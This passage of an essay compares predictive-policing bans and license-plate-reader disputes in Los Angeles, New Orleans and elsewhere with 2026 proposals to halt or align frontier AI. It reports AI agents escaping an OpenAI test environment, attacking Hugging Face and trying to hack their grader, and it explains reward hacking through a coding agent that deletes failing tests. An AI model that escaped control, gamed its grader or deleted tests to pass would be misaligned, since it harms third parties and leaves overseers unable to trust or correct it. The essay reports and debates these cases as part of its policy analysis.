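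SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled in 2024, but did not give the number of customers. It credited new features and staff shortages, though former Geolitica customers may account for some of the growth. The product shows officers "focused patrol zones", warrants and possible gang areas on their phones. A department could use it to do much of what LASER and PredPol did without buying anything called predictive policing.

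The company also sells gunshot detectors and license plate readers. The Appeal's *Some Cities Are Ditching ShotSpotter* argues that such interlocking services make it nearly impossible for police departments to leave these vendors. Its example is Chicago, which had committed almost $50 million by the time it decided to drop the gunshot detectors, after organizers campaigned against them.

### Los Angeles and license plate readers in 2026

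The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's recent work suggests that it judges whether a program has ended by whether police still pursue its purpose. In *WEEKLY UPDATE 08/31* (2026), the coalition said its fight against data-driven policing would now include real-time crime centers, which it calls "spy hubs" that receive data from license plate readers and other live sources. A week earlier, in *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026), it accused the LAPD of continuing to lie about plate readers.

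A plate reader photographs passing cars and checks their plates against a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. It does not forecast anything, so a city could ban predictive policing and keep its plate readers. The coalition groups the two together because officers use both to decide whom or where to target.

The department's three-year contract with Flock Safety, which had 138 pole-mounted cameras in the city, expired on July 11, 2026. According to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026), the Inspector General recommended against installing new plate readers or signing new contracts for them until the city had gathered more public comment and reassessed its vendors. The Police Commission accepted the recommendation on July 14. But the department was already seeking a new agreement with Flock, as *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license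 plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026) also reported later that month.

In September, the same commission approved a free three-month trial with a different vendor, Axon. The plan was to put 30 cameras on streetlights (*Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program*, 2026). On October 6, the city council voted 10-4 to review the decision (*LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts*, 2026).

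On October 27, nine of the 15 council members voted to send the license plate reader trial back to the commission, one short of the ten votes needed, so the trial went ahead (Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026; MyNewsLA, *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA*, 2026). In July, the council had voted 8-6 against putting a measure on the November ballot that would have let it set police policy (Los Angeles Council District 13, *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes*, 2026).

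Even the council members who opposed the trial mostly asked for safeguards. Hugo Soto-Martinez, who led them, wanted an independent audit of past use, commission oversight of data sharing and tighter limits on who could use the system. John Lee, who supported the trial, wanted an audit before any expansion. Members had gone further in a May motion to the Los Angeles City Council (2026), which asked the commission to make no new agreements with Flock but named no other company.

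The department defended plate readers with figures from August and September 2025, when alerts led police to recover 337 stolen vehicles and make 74 arrests. Those are real benefits, but the figures do not show how many of the vehicles police would have found anyway.

| | Contract | Software or equipment | Practice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | The department's own program | Points and bulletins ended | Continues in a narrower form | Continues |
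| PredPol | Ended in 2020 | Ended | Continues with heat maps | Continues |
| Flock plate readers | Expired in July 2026 | Deployment suspended | Continues with other vendors | Continues |

Denver also kept plate readers but switched vendors, from Flock to Axon. The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026) reports that the council voted 7-6 in March 2026 to pay Axon $150,000 for 50 cameras for a year. City workers took down the Flock cameras the same day.

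### What the California bans prohibit

A legal ban can end a practice in a way that a lapsed contract cannot, but only if its wording covers the practice. Santa Cruz's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) covers software "used to predict information or trends about crime", including where crimes will happen and who is likely to commit or suffer them. It could cover the LAPD's heat maps if officers used them to predict where crime would happen. It might not cover LASER's checklist, because officers could add up the points without software.

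Santa Cruz is often described as having banned predictive policing outright, but the ban is conditional. The council can approve a tool by resolution if it finds that the tool

- meets the standard of scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research
- protects everyone's civil rights and liberties
- will not perpetuate bias.

These conditions could be hard to meet, but software that met them would be welcome. That may be why PredPol's maker supported the ban. Its chief executive said agencies should have a process to prevent racially unequal outcomes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The company already had a published trial and a formula that did not use race.

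The ban also required very little change from the police, because they had stopped using PredPol in 2017. An ACLU lawyer heard no speaker oppose it. The ban was still in the *Santa Cruz Municipal Code* in an edition current through April 2026. Anyone injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it, but must first give the city 90 days to fix the problem.

The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) prohibits the city from using predictive policing or biometric surveillance, which identifies people by features such as their voice. According to EFF, the council passed it unanimously and it took effect immediately. KTVU's *Oakland 1st to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance tech* reports that Brian Hofer, the advocate of oversight laws whom the coalition had criticized, helped write it with police and city staff. So at least one ban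 came from the kind of cooperation with police that the coalition rejects.

Sebastopol, also in California, prohibits its departments from obtaining or using predictive policing technology or any information that comes from it. Without the rule on information, a department could avoid the ban by asking another agency for its forecasts. Staff who receive such information by accident must report it to the council within seven days.

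### How New Orleans loosened one ban and kept another

New Orleans allows the best comparison, because its council banned four technologies in one ordinance in 2020. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* lists three of them: facial recognition, predictive policing and software that tracks people by other characteristics. The fourth was cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers. The facial recognition ban also covered data that others had obtained with the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*.

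In early 2022, Mayor LaToya Cantrell proposed letting New Orleans use any surveillance technology to find people wanted for violent crimes, sex crimes or crimes against children. That could have included predictive policing software, according to The Lens' *Mayor Cantrell moves to reverse bans on facial recognition* (2022). Her ally on the council withdrew that version and introduced a narrower one. The council passed it 4-2 in July, during a surge in violent crime, Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reported.

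The Times-Picayune (2022) reported that police could now request facial recognition for specified violent crimes, but that the ban on predictive policing remained. The same council had passed both bans on the same day, and both faced the same rise in crime. The facial recognition ban was most likely loosened because police wanted the technology to identify suspects in past crimes, while few people were asking for crime forecasts.

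The council later added safeguards. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* reports that police had to tell the council every three months how often they requested searches and whether these led to arrests, but did not need a judge's approval. The police had no facial recognition system of their own and sent requests to a data-sharing center at the state police. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would let officers use the technology to locate someone in investigations of listed crimes if a lieutenant approved.

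Police soon went beyond even these looser rules. In *Project Dystopia*, Agaro (2025) describes Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that had more than 200 facial recognition cameras in the city and sent police live alerts when the cameras spotted people on its lists. Agaro calls the police's use of this system a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance. By July 2025, the council was considering whether to authorize it.

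Virginia loosened its rules even faster. Reuters reported in 2022 that the state was ending its ban on local police use of facial recognition a year after approving the ban.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

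The ban applies only to systems that rely "solely" on a profile. If police combine a profile with other evidence, the Act generally treats the system as high-risk, and they can use it under certain conditions. The ban mostly does not cover place-based prediction.

Neither Los Angeles program would clearly have been illegal under this article. PredPol made forecasts about places rather than people, and LASER's checklist was probably too simple to count as an AI system. Even if the LAPD had automated the checklist, it could have argued that LASER didn't rely on profiling alone, because it also gave points for arrests.

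A better candidate is a program in Pasco County, Florida, that Purves and colleagues describe. Its algorithm gave people points for arrests and for being suspected of certain crimes, and extra points for appearing in five or more crime reports, including as a witness or victim. A court would still have to decide whether this scoring was profiling alone.

| Ban | Place-based prediction | Person-based prediction | Later history |
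|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz, 2020 | Prohibited unless the council approves it | Prohibited unless the council approves it | In the city code as of April 2026 |
| Oakland, 2021 | Prohibited as predictive policing technology | Prohibited as predictive policing technology | Took effect immediately |
| New Orleans, 2020 | Prohibited as predictive policing | Prohibited as predictive policing | Survived the 2022 rollback |
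| EU AI Act | Mostly allowed | Prohibited if based solely on profiling or personality | In effect since February 2025 |

### Where prediction has grown

Purves and colleagues expected similar bans to follow in other American cities, but they also thought police use of data-driven methods was growing quickly. City bans do not bind federal agencies. In November 2025, the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was using license plate readers to monitor drivers across the country. An algorithm flagged cars whose routes looked suspicious, and local police sometimes stopped them for minor violations such as failing to signal. According to reports in September 2026, the agency was also using financial data.

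The Border Patrol's program weakens the distinction between plate readers and prediction. Using a camera to check for stolen cars does not involve prediction, but the stored records can later be used to score drivers. A city that bans predictive software but shares its plate data may be supplying data for another agency's predictions.

Police drones have also spread, despite local opposition. A ban on prediction would not normally cover a drone that flies to an emergency call, because the drone is responding to a person's report.

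In Britain, campaigners are still arguing over whether to ban predictive policing or control it. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that almost three quarters of UK police forces had used such tools, and called for a ban on both place-based and person-based prediction. Liberty, a civil liberties group, has called for safeguards, although its earlier report, *Policing by Machine* (2019), urged police to stop using these programs.

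Amnesty's ban would stop a British police force from using a heat map to plan patrols, while safeguards would let it continue under supervision. Safeguards are easier for a government to accept, and they could also cover drones and plate readers, which a ban on prediction would miss. But police may ignore limits on a tool they find useful, as they did in New Orleans. They may ignore a ban too, although outsiders can more easily detect the use of a forbidden tool than the misuse of a permitted one.

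### What makes a ban last

The bans that survived covered tools that police did not much want. Santa Cruz's police had given up PredPol three years before the ban, and in New Orleans the pressure was for facial recognition. These few cases suggest that a ban's survival depends more on police demand for the tool than on the ban's wording. Santa Cruz's ban has lasted even though the council can easily approve exceptions, but nobody appears to have asked for one.

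Wording affects how much a surviving ban achieves. If a ban names a company, police can switch to another vendor, while Santa Cruz's definition would still apply if PredPol's formula returned under a different name. Sebastopol's wording also covers forecasts that come from someone else. Giving residents the right to sue helps too, because a city council may be reluctant to enforce a ban against its own police.

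Staff shortages could make bans harder to sustain. SoundThinking promotes ResourceRouter with a quote from a police chief who says he can manage with 50 officers in a department budgeted for nearly 100. In Los Angeles, Councilwoman Traci Park defended the plate readers partly by arguing that the LAPD was struggling to recruit and keep officers. A department that cannot fill its patrol shifts has a stronger reason to want forecasts than Santa Cruz's police had in 2020.

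## What people who want to stop frontier AI and people who want to align it propose

In 2026, campaigners, researchers and AI companies all called for frontier AI to slow down, but meant different things. Some want a halt until scientists agree that more powerful systems are safe, a few want a lasting ban, and the largest companies want to keep building at a slower pace.

Many of them cite an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors,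 writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that are just as misaligned could take over the entire internet.

### Halting until it is safe

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit published in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift the ban only once there is

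- broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable
- "strong public buy-in".

The statement has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

The ban would remain until both conditions were met, so even solving alignment would not lift it without public agreement. The statement defines neither condition. A government would have to decide whether agreement among 80 percent of specialists is a broad consensus, and whether a referendum or an opinion poll shows buy-in. It would also have to decide which of today's training projects count as developing superintelligence. The ban is not meant to cover AI in general, since the Future of Life Institute thinks AI tools could help solve pressing problems.

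Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted a treaty with much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation anyone can use to train a model.

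| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips from the factory onward and allow groups equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI.

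A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. If better methods tripled training efficiency every year, then after two years a developer using 10²⁴ calculations could match a model that would have taken nine times as many at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence. That research may be harder to police than chips because people can work out ideas without a data center.

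Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have solved the critical problems in alignment, potentially for decades. They think it has to be global, because they estimate that a Chinese company might catch up in six months if the United States paused alone. They accept that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They say the political will for it does not exist yet.

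### The lawsuit against five companies

On November 12, 2026, four advocacy groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would cover more capable systems and also bar AI from independently directing research into them.

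The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund and others, relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and know that the systems do not consistently do what the companies intend.

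That argument depends on alignment being unsolved, so a reliable method of control would remove much of the case for the order. Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) says the halt would last until the companies can address the risks. But an order would bind only the companies in the suit. Amodei's 25 percent figure is also only one person's guess.

California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, partly under the same state law, but specifically over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this view, better testing could have prevented the attack, whereas the advocacy groups see it as a sign of worse to come.

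### A ban that lasts

A smaller group doubts that alignment research helps at all. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, start from an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety work may increase the risk of extinction:

1. Humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research to survive.
2. People are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm.
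3. Safety work prevents the smaller accidents that could persuade them.

Sterri and Skjelbred add that alignment techniques arguably made AI reliable enough to sell, which paid for faster development. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest letting accidents happen and using them to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this morally doubtful. They also expect companies to present an accident as a fixable glitch, and caution that the most dangerous systems might give no warning.

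They would rather use unemployment, arguing that if AI replaced workers quickly enough, labor movements around the world could force governments to ban frontier research. Because gradual job losses might not unite workers, their strategy could mean supporting faster automation in the short run. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely, and that the plan might fail if the public learned of it.

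The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of step 2. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and the advocacy groups open their complaint with it, but it has not produced a ban. The attorney general's narrower account also resembles the "fixable glitch" that Sterri and Skjelbred predicted. Because the attack hurt nobody, it is weak evidence of how people would react to a deadly one. A bigger problem with Sterri and Skjelbred's plan is that it could speed up the spread of a technology they think may kill everyone.

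### Leaving the companies

Other people refuse to work for the companies. On September 9, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Key staff members who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, which had not happened after earlier resignations of this kind, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days.

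Yoshua Bengio (2026), a computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, then asked others to leave too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the idea that each company, or each country, must win the race because the others can't be trusted. He concedes that staff who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders.

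Bengio still wants people to build AI, but he is asking researchers to do alignment work at organizations without shareholders. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to develop systems that are safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to that work.

*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Benton gives this as the reason for moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before quitting, wants AI labs to run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Nuclear plants keep operating under strict rules, so Robinson is asking for regulation rather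 than a halt. If many people like Benton and Robinson leave, the companies could lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous project.

Some objections to AI have little to do with superintelligence. In *Resisting AI* (2022), Dan McQuillan argues that existing AI deepens social injustice, and proposes people's councils to resist and restructure it. Better alignment would not answer that objection if it made the model do exactly what an unjust institution wanted.

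### What a halt is for

Most of these proposals make the halt depend on alignment or some other proof of safety.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could restart |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | After researchers solve the critical alignment problems |
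| The advocacy groups' lawsuit | More capable models at five companies | When the companies can address the risks |
| Sterri and Skjelbred | Frontier AI research | The ban is meant to last |

Someone who supports the first three could therefore spend a career on alignment without contradiction. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed a statement on pacing in July, said that going slower would give people "much-needed time to make it go well". Supporters disagree with the companies mainly about whether the companies should keep building more capable models while alignment research continues.

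The answer depends partly on whether researchers can learn enough from the models they already have. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument is a good reply to people who wanted a pause in 2023, but it also helps those who want one now. If researchers can still learn so much from current models, they could use a halt well.

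### What alignment tries to repair

Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those weights what the model will do in a new situation.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding agent whenever a program passes all its tests. The agent can fix a bug in the program or delete the test that fails because of it. Both earn the reward, so training may strengthen either habit. A developer who notices can penalize deleting tests, but the agent may then find another shortcut that the developer did not foresee. Alignment researchers therefore want good behavior to carry over to situations that were not part of training.

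Current methods often fall short of this. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still easily write prompts that make a model produce what its developer tried to prevent. Models also exploit unintended shortcuts and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. That assessment dates from 2025, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack sought a similar shortcut when they tried to hack their grader.

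Such shortcuts would be a problem for anyone who wants to lift a ban once AI is safe. A developer could train a model to pass the official test without making it safer elsewhere, so regulators would need tests the developer had not seen.

Scher and colleagues also expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced models, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. If they are right, good behavior in today's models would be weak evidence that later ones will behave well, and researchers could learn less from current models than Amodei hopes.

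Failures outside the laboratory are hard to measure. Irreplaceable Education Fund lists agents that broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police, and cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of such events. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Even a low rate might not be reassuring, since one incident involving much more capable agents could do enormous damage.

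### Why the companies keep building

Amodei argues for staying at the frontier because others will build powerful AI anyway. He argues that if careful companies stay out, authoritarian states may get there first, and cures and economic growth may come later or not at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company can improve the whole industry through a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

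He concedes that this works best for a leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Judging whether Anthropic has reduced the overall risk requires weighing the practices it spread against how much it sped up the field. The stories about recruits are evidence only that the practices spread. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about and questions whether the industry should police itself.

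The companies' statements about slowing down became stronger over the year, but none of the main statements proposed a halt. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow down later, so people could sign without wanting to slow down yet.

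On September 12, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

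Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with such evaluators by November. The first step makes a slowdown easier to verify, but the second sets the limits on speed, which depend on competitors and governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The second step quickly met obstacles, including competition, profit and resistance from President Donald Trump (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". AI users in Florida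 and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' agreement to slow down illegally restrains competition (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*).

In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of frontier development. He wants development to continue unless there is good evidence that it can't be safe, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The *Statement on Superintelligence* puts the burden of proof on the builders instead, calling for development to stop until there is good evidence that it is safe.

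### People who reject both positions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that superintelligence should drive policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organizations adapt slowly. They expect AI to change the economy slowly too, which would give society time to respond.

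They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also doubt that alignment can be the main defense against misuse, because a model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, may not have enough context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. They would rather improve email filters and other protections outside the model. To keep control of AI agents, they recommend familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

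The Hugging Face attack is evidence for and against this view. If the attorney general is right, ordinary security and oversight could have prevented it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the agents chose their targets without instructions from a criminal, so defenses against human misuse would not have been enough. Amodei also reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. Hospitals and governments may still adopt AI slowly, but an agent that escapes from a laboratory can do damage before anyone else has adopted it.

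## Whether the abolition and reform split carries over to frontier AI

Few writers have compared the debates over police technology and frontier AI, and the two who come closest reach different conclusions. Ethan Zuckerman supports refusing police technology but doubts the case for pausing AI. Simon Chesterman treats a ban on superintelligence as the punitive option, which makes alignment seem comparable to the alternative to prison.

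### Two existing comparisons

Zuckerman's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (Prospect, 2023) starts with prisons. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement. The usual objection is that if careful architects refuse the work, less careful ones will do it. Zuckerman replies that a better-designed prison still keeps an unjust system going, and that refusing can be a first step toward shrinking it.

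Zuckerman thinks refusal may also be right for police use of facial recognition. Robert Williams, a Black man in Michigan, spent 30 hours in custody after software misidentified him from blurry video. More accurate software might have prevented that arrest, but he doubts that accuracy is enough when surveillance mostly leads to penalties for poor and marginalized people.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for AI development to pause for at least six months. Zuckerman thought six months was far too short to deal with a threat to human existence. He also suspected that some such warnings work as advertising and distract from the people AI is already harming. His two positions are consistent because he judges a proposal by whether it helps those people. But he was writing three years before the attack on Hugging Face, which showed that AI agents can escape their developer's control,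 although the attack hurt nobody.

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes prohibition and alignment as two ways for the law to deal with superintelligence. He calls alignment "educational rather than carceral" because it tries to teach machines human norms instead of forbidding them to exist. This makes prohibition the carceral option, although "carceral" normally describes what abolitionists want to end.

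The metaphor is loose, because a ban would restrain developers and chip owners, not imprison a machine. But it points to a difference between the two disputes. Ending LASER took a power from the police, while halting frontier AI would give governments new powers to track chips and inspect data centers. Zuckerman mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, proposed that governments be willing to destroy a rogue data center with an airstrike. A group that opposes surveillance could therefore reject a ban on AI for the same reason it rejected LASER.

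Most other work that mentions both AI and abolition addresses a different question. Wang and colleagues, for example, ask how AI could support abolitionists, not whether to stop or align it.

### Whether a repaired tool still serves its owner

Abolitionists argued that a fairer and more accurate LASER would still have served the police. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Ball and Hackemann (2026), similarly argues that the alignment methods used to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre.

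| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Remove personal information and adult websites | Remove texts containing forbidden political keywords |
| Later training | Teach the model to refuse dangerous requests | Teach it to refuse criticism of the government |
| Controls on the running model | Block dangerous answers | Block politically sensitive answers |

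Ball and Hackemann give examples from all three stages. China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk's company changed the hidden instructions of its model Grok to fit his political views.

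These cases support the abolitionist argument. Better alignment gives more control to whoever chooses the values, and the methods don't ensure that they choose good ones. A model trained to follow good values might refuse to help a censor, but someone still has to decide which values are good.

The argument does not carry over to misalignment, which is a failure to do what someone intended. LASER's harm came largely from what its designers intended police to do, which was to find the people on the list and remove them from the neighborhood. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Alignment research could prevent that kind of unintended harm, whereas a more reliable LASER would have done more harm by working as intended.

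Grok shows that one model can cause harm both when it behaves as its company intended and when it doesn't. The company meant to change Grok's politics, but some of the new instructions also led it to praise Hitler, which the company presumably did not want. Better alignment would have removed the praise for Hitler and left the political slant in place.

The interests of owners and the public are also closer in AI than in policing. The LAPD could benefit from LASER even if the program harmed the people on its list. An AI system that escaped everyone's control would threaten its owner too, so even an owner who would use AI for censorship has a reason to want alignment to work.

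Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They cite suicides linked to faulty or missing safeguards, and they expect misalignment to become more dangerous as AI acts with less supervision. They also describe the opposite view, that adults should be free to ask a model anything, just as they can write anything in a word processor without it checking the content. On that view, ways around a model's safeguards protect people's freedom. In the Los Angeles dispute, by contrast, nobody argued for keeping PredPol and its flaws because the flaws protected people.

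To limit misuse, Ball and Hackemann recommend independent audits, tests for censorship and competition between many models. Competition would let users switch to another model if one company slanted its own. It could also make a coordinated slowdown harder, because more companies would have to agree to it.

### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

The coalition argues that reform strengthens the police. The closest argument about AI comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal fall. They argue that safety work may do the same for AI:

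1. AI will suffer a safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we shouldn't take it.

We therefore shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers define "failure" as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the Hugging Face attack would not count.

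A small calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of harm, and that the figure grows by 20 percent a year. If AI has a 50 percent chance of failing in each year until it fails, the expected harm of the first failure is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.125 × 1.44 + … = 1.25

Now suppose safety work cuts the annual chance to 25 percent:

0.25 × 1 + 0.1875 × 1.2 + 0.1406 × 1.44 + … = 2.5

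The first failure now comes in year four on average instead of year two, but it does twice as much harm. The result depends heavily on the first premise. If the same safety work also had a 60 percent chance of permanently preventing failure, the expected harm would be 40 percent of 2.5, or 1, and the work would be worth doing.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, which causing damage does not. Using AI to improve safety might not help enough, because it could be disastrous if AI's power to do harm got ahead of safety even briefly.

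Those who favor mitigation reject the second premise, since a net or a cushion makes a high fall less harmful. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing antiviral drugs. They also concede that fixing handles to the rock for a falling climber to grab could be a great idea. But they doubt that anyone could undo the damage from a very powerful AI, and any deaths would be permanent.

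A third group, whom they call holists, says it's a mistake to look only at the first failure. People might learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a catastrophe. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will be larger, but we should obviously save the village anyway. The philosophers reply that an AI catastrophe isn't certain in the way those later attacks are. They also think safety measures could bring one about sooner, because an AI industry that seems safe attracts more money and advances faster.

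That last point is the closest to the coalition's claim that reform brings the police bigger budgets. It needs the same kind of evidence, here a comparison of AI investment with and without the safety work, which the paper does not provide.

The first premise is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that alignment can't succeed well enough or for long enough, which defenders of alignment dispute. In a reply to critics of a separate paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne maintain that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. If they are wrong, alignment may never fail.

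Even if the premises are right, they do not apply to every safety measure. A reader commenting on *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon*, the paper's page on the forum LessWrong, objects that the main safety measure people argue for is a halt. A halt stops the climber from climbing higher, so the third premise is false for it. The argument therefore supports stopping AI over making it safer, and the paper lists a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the argument's possible consequences.

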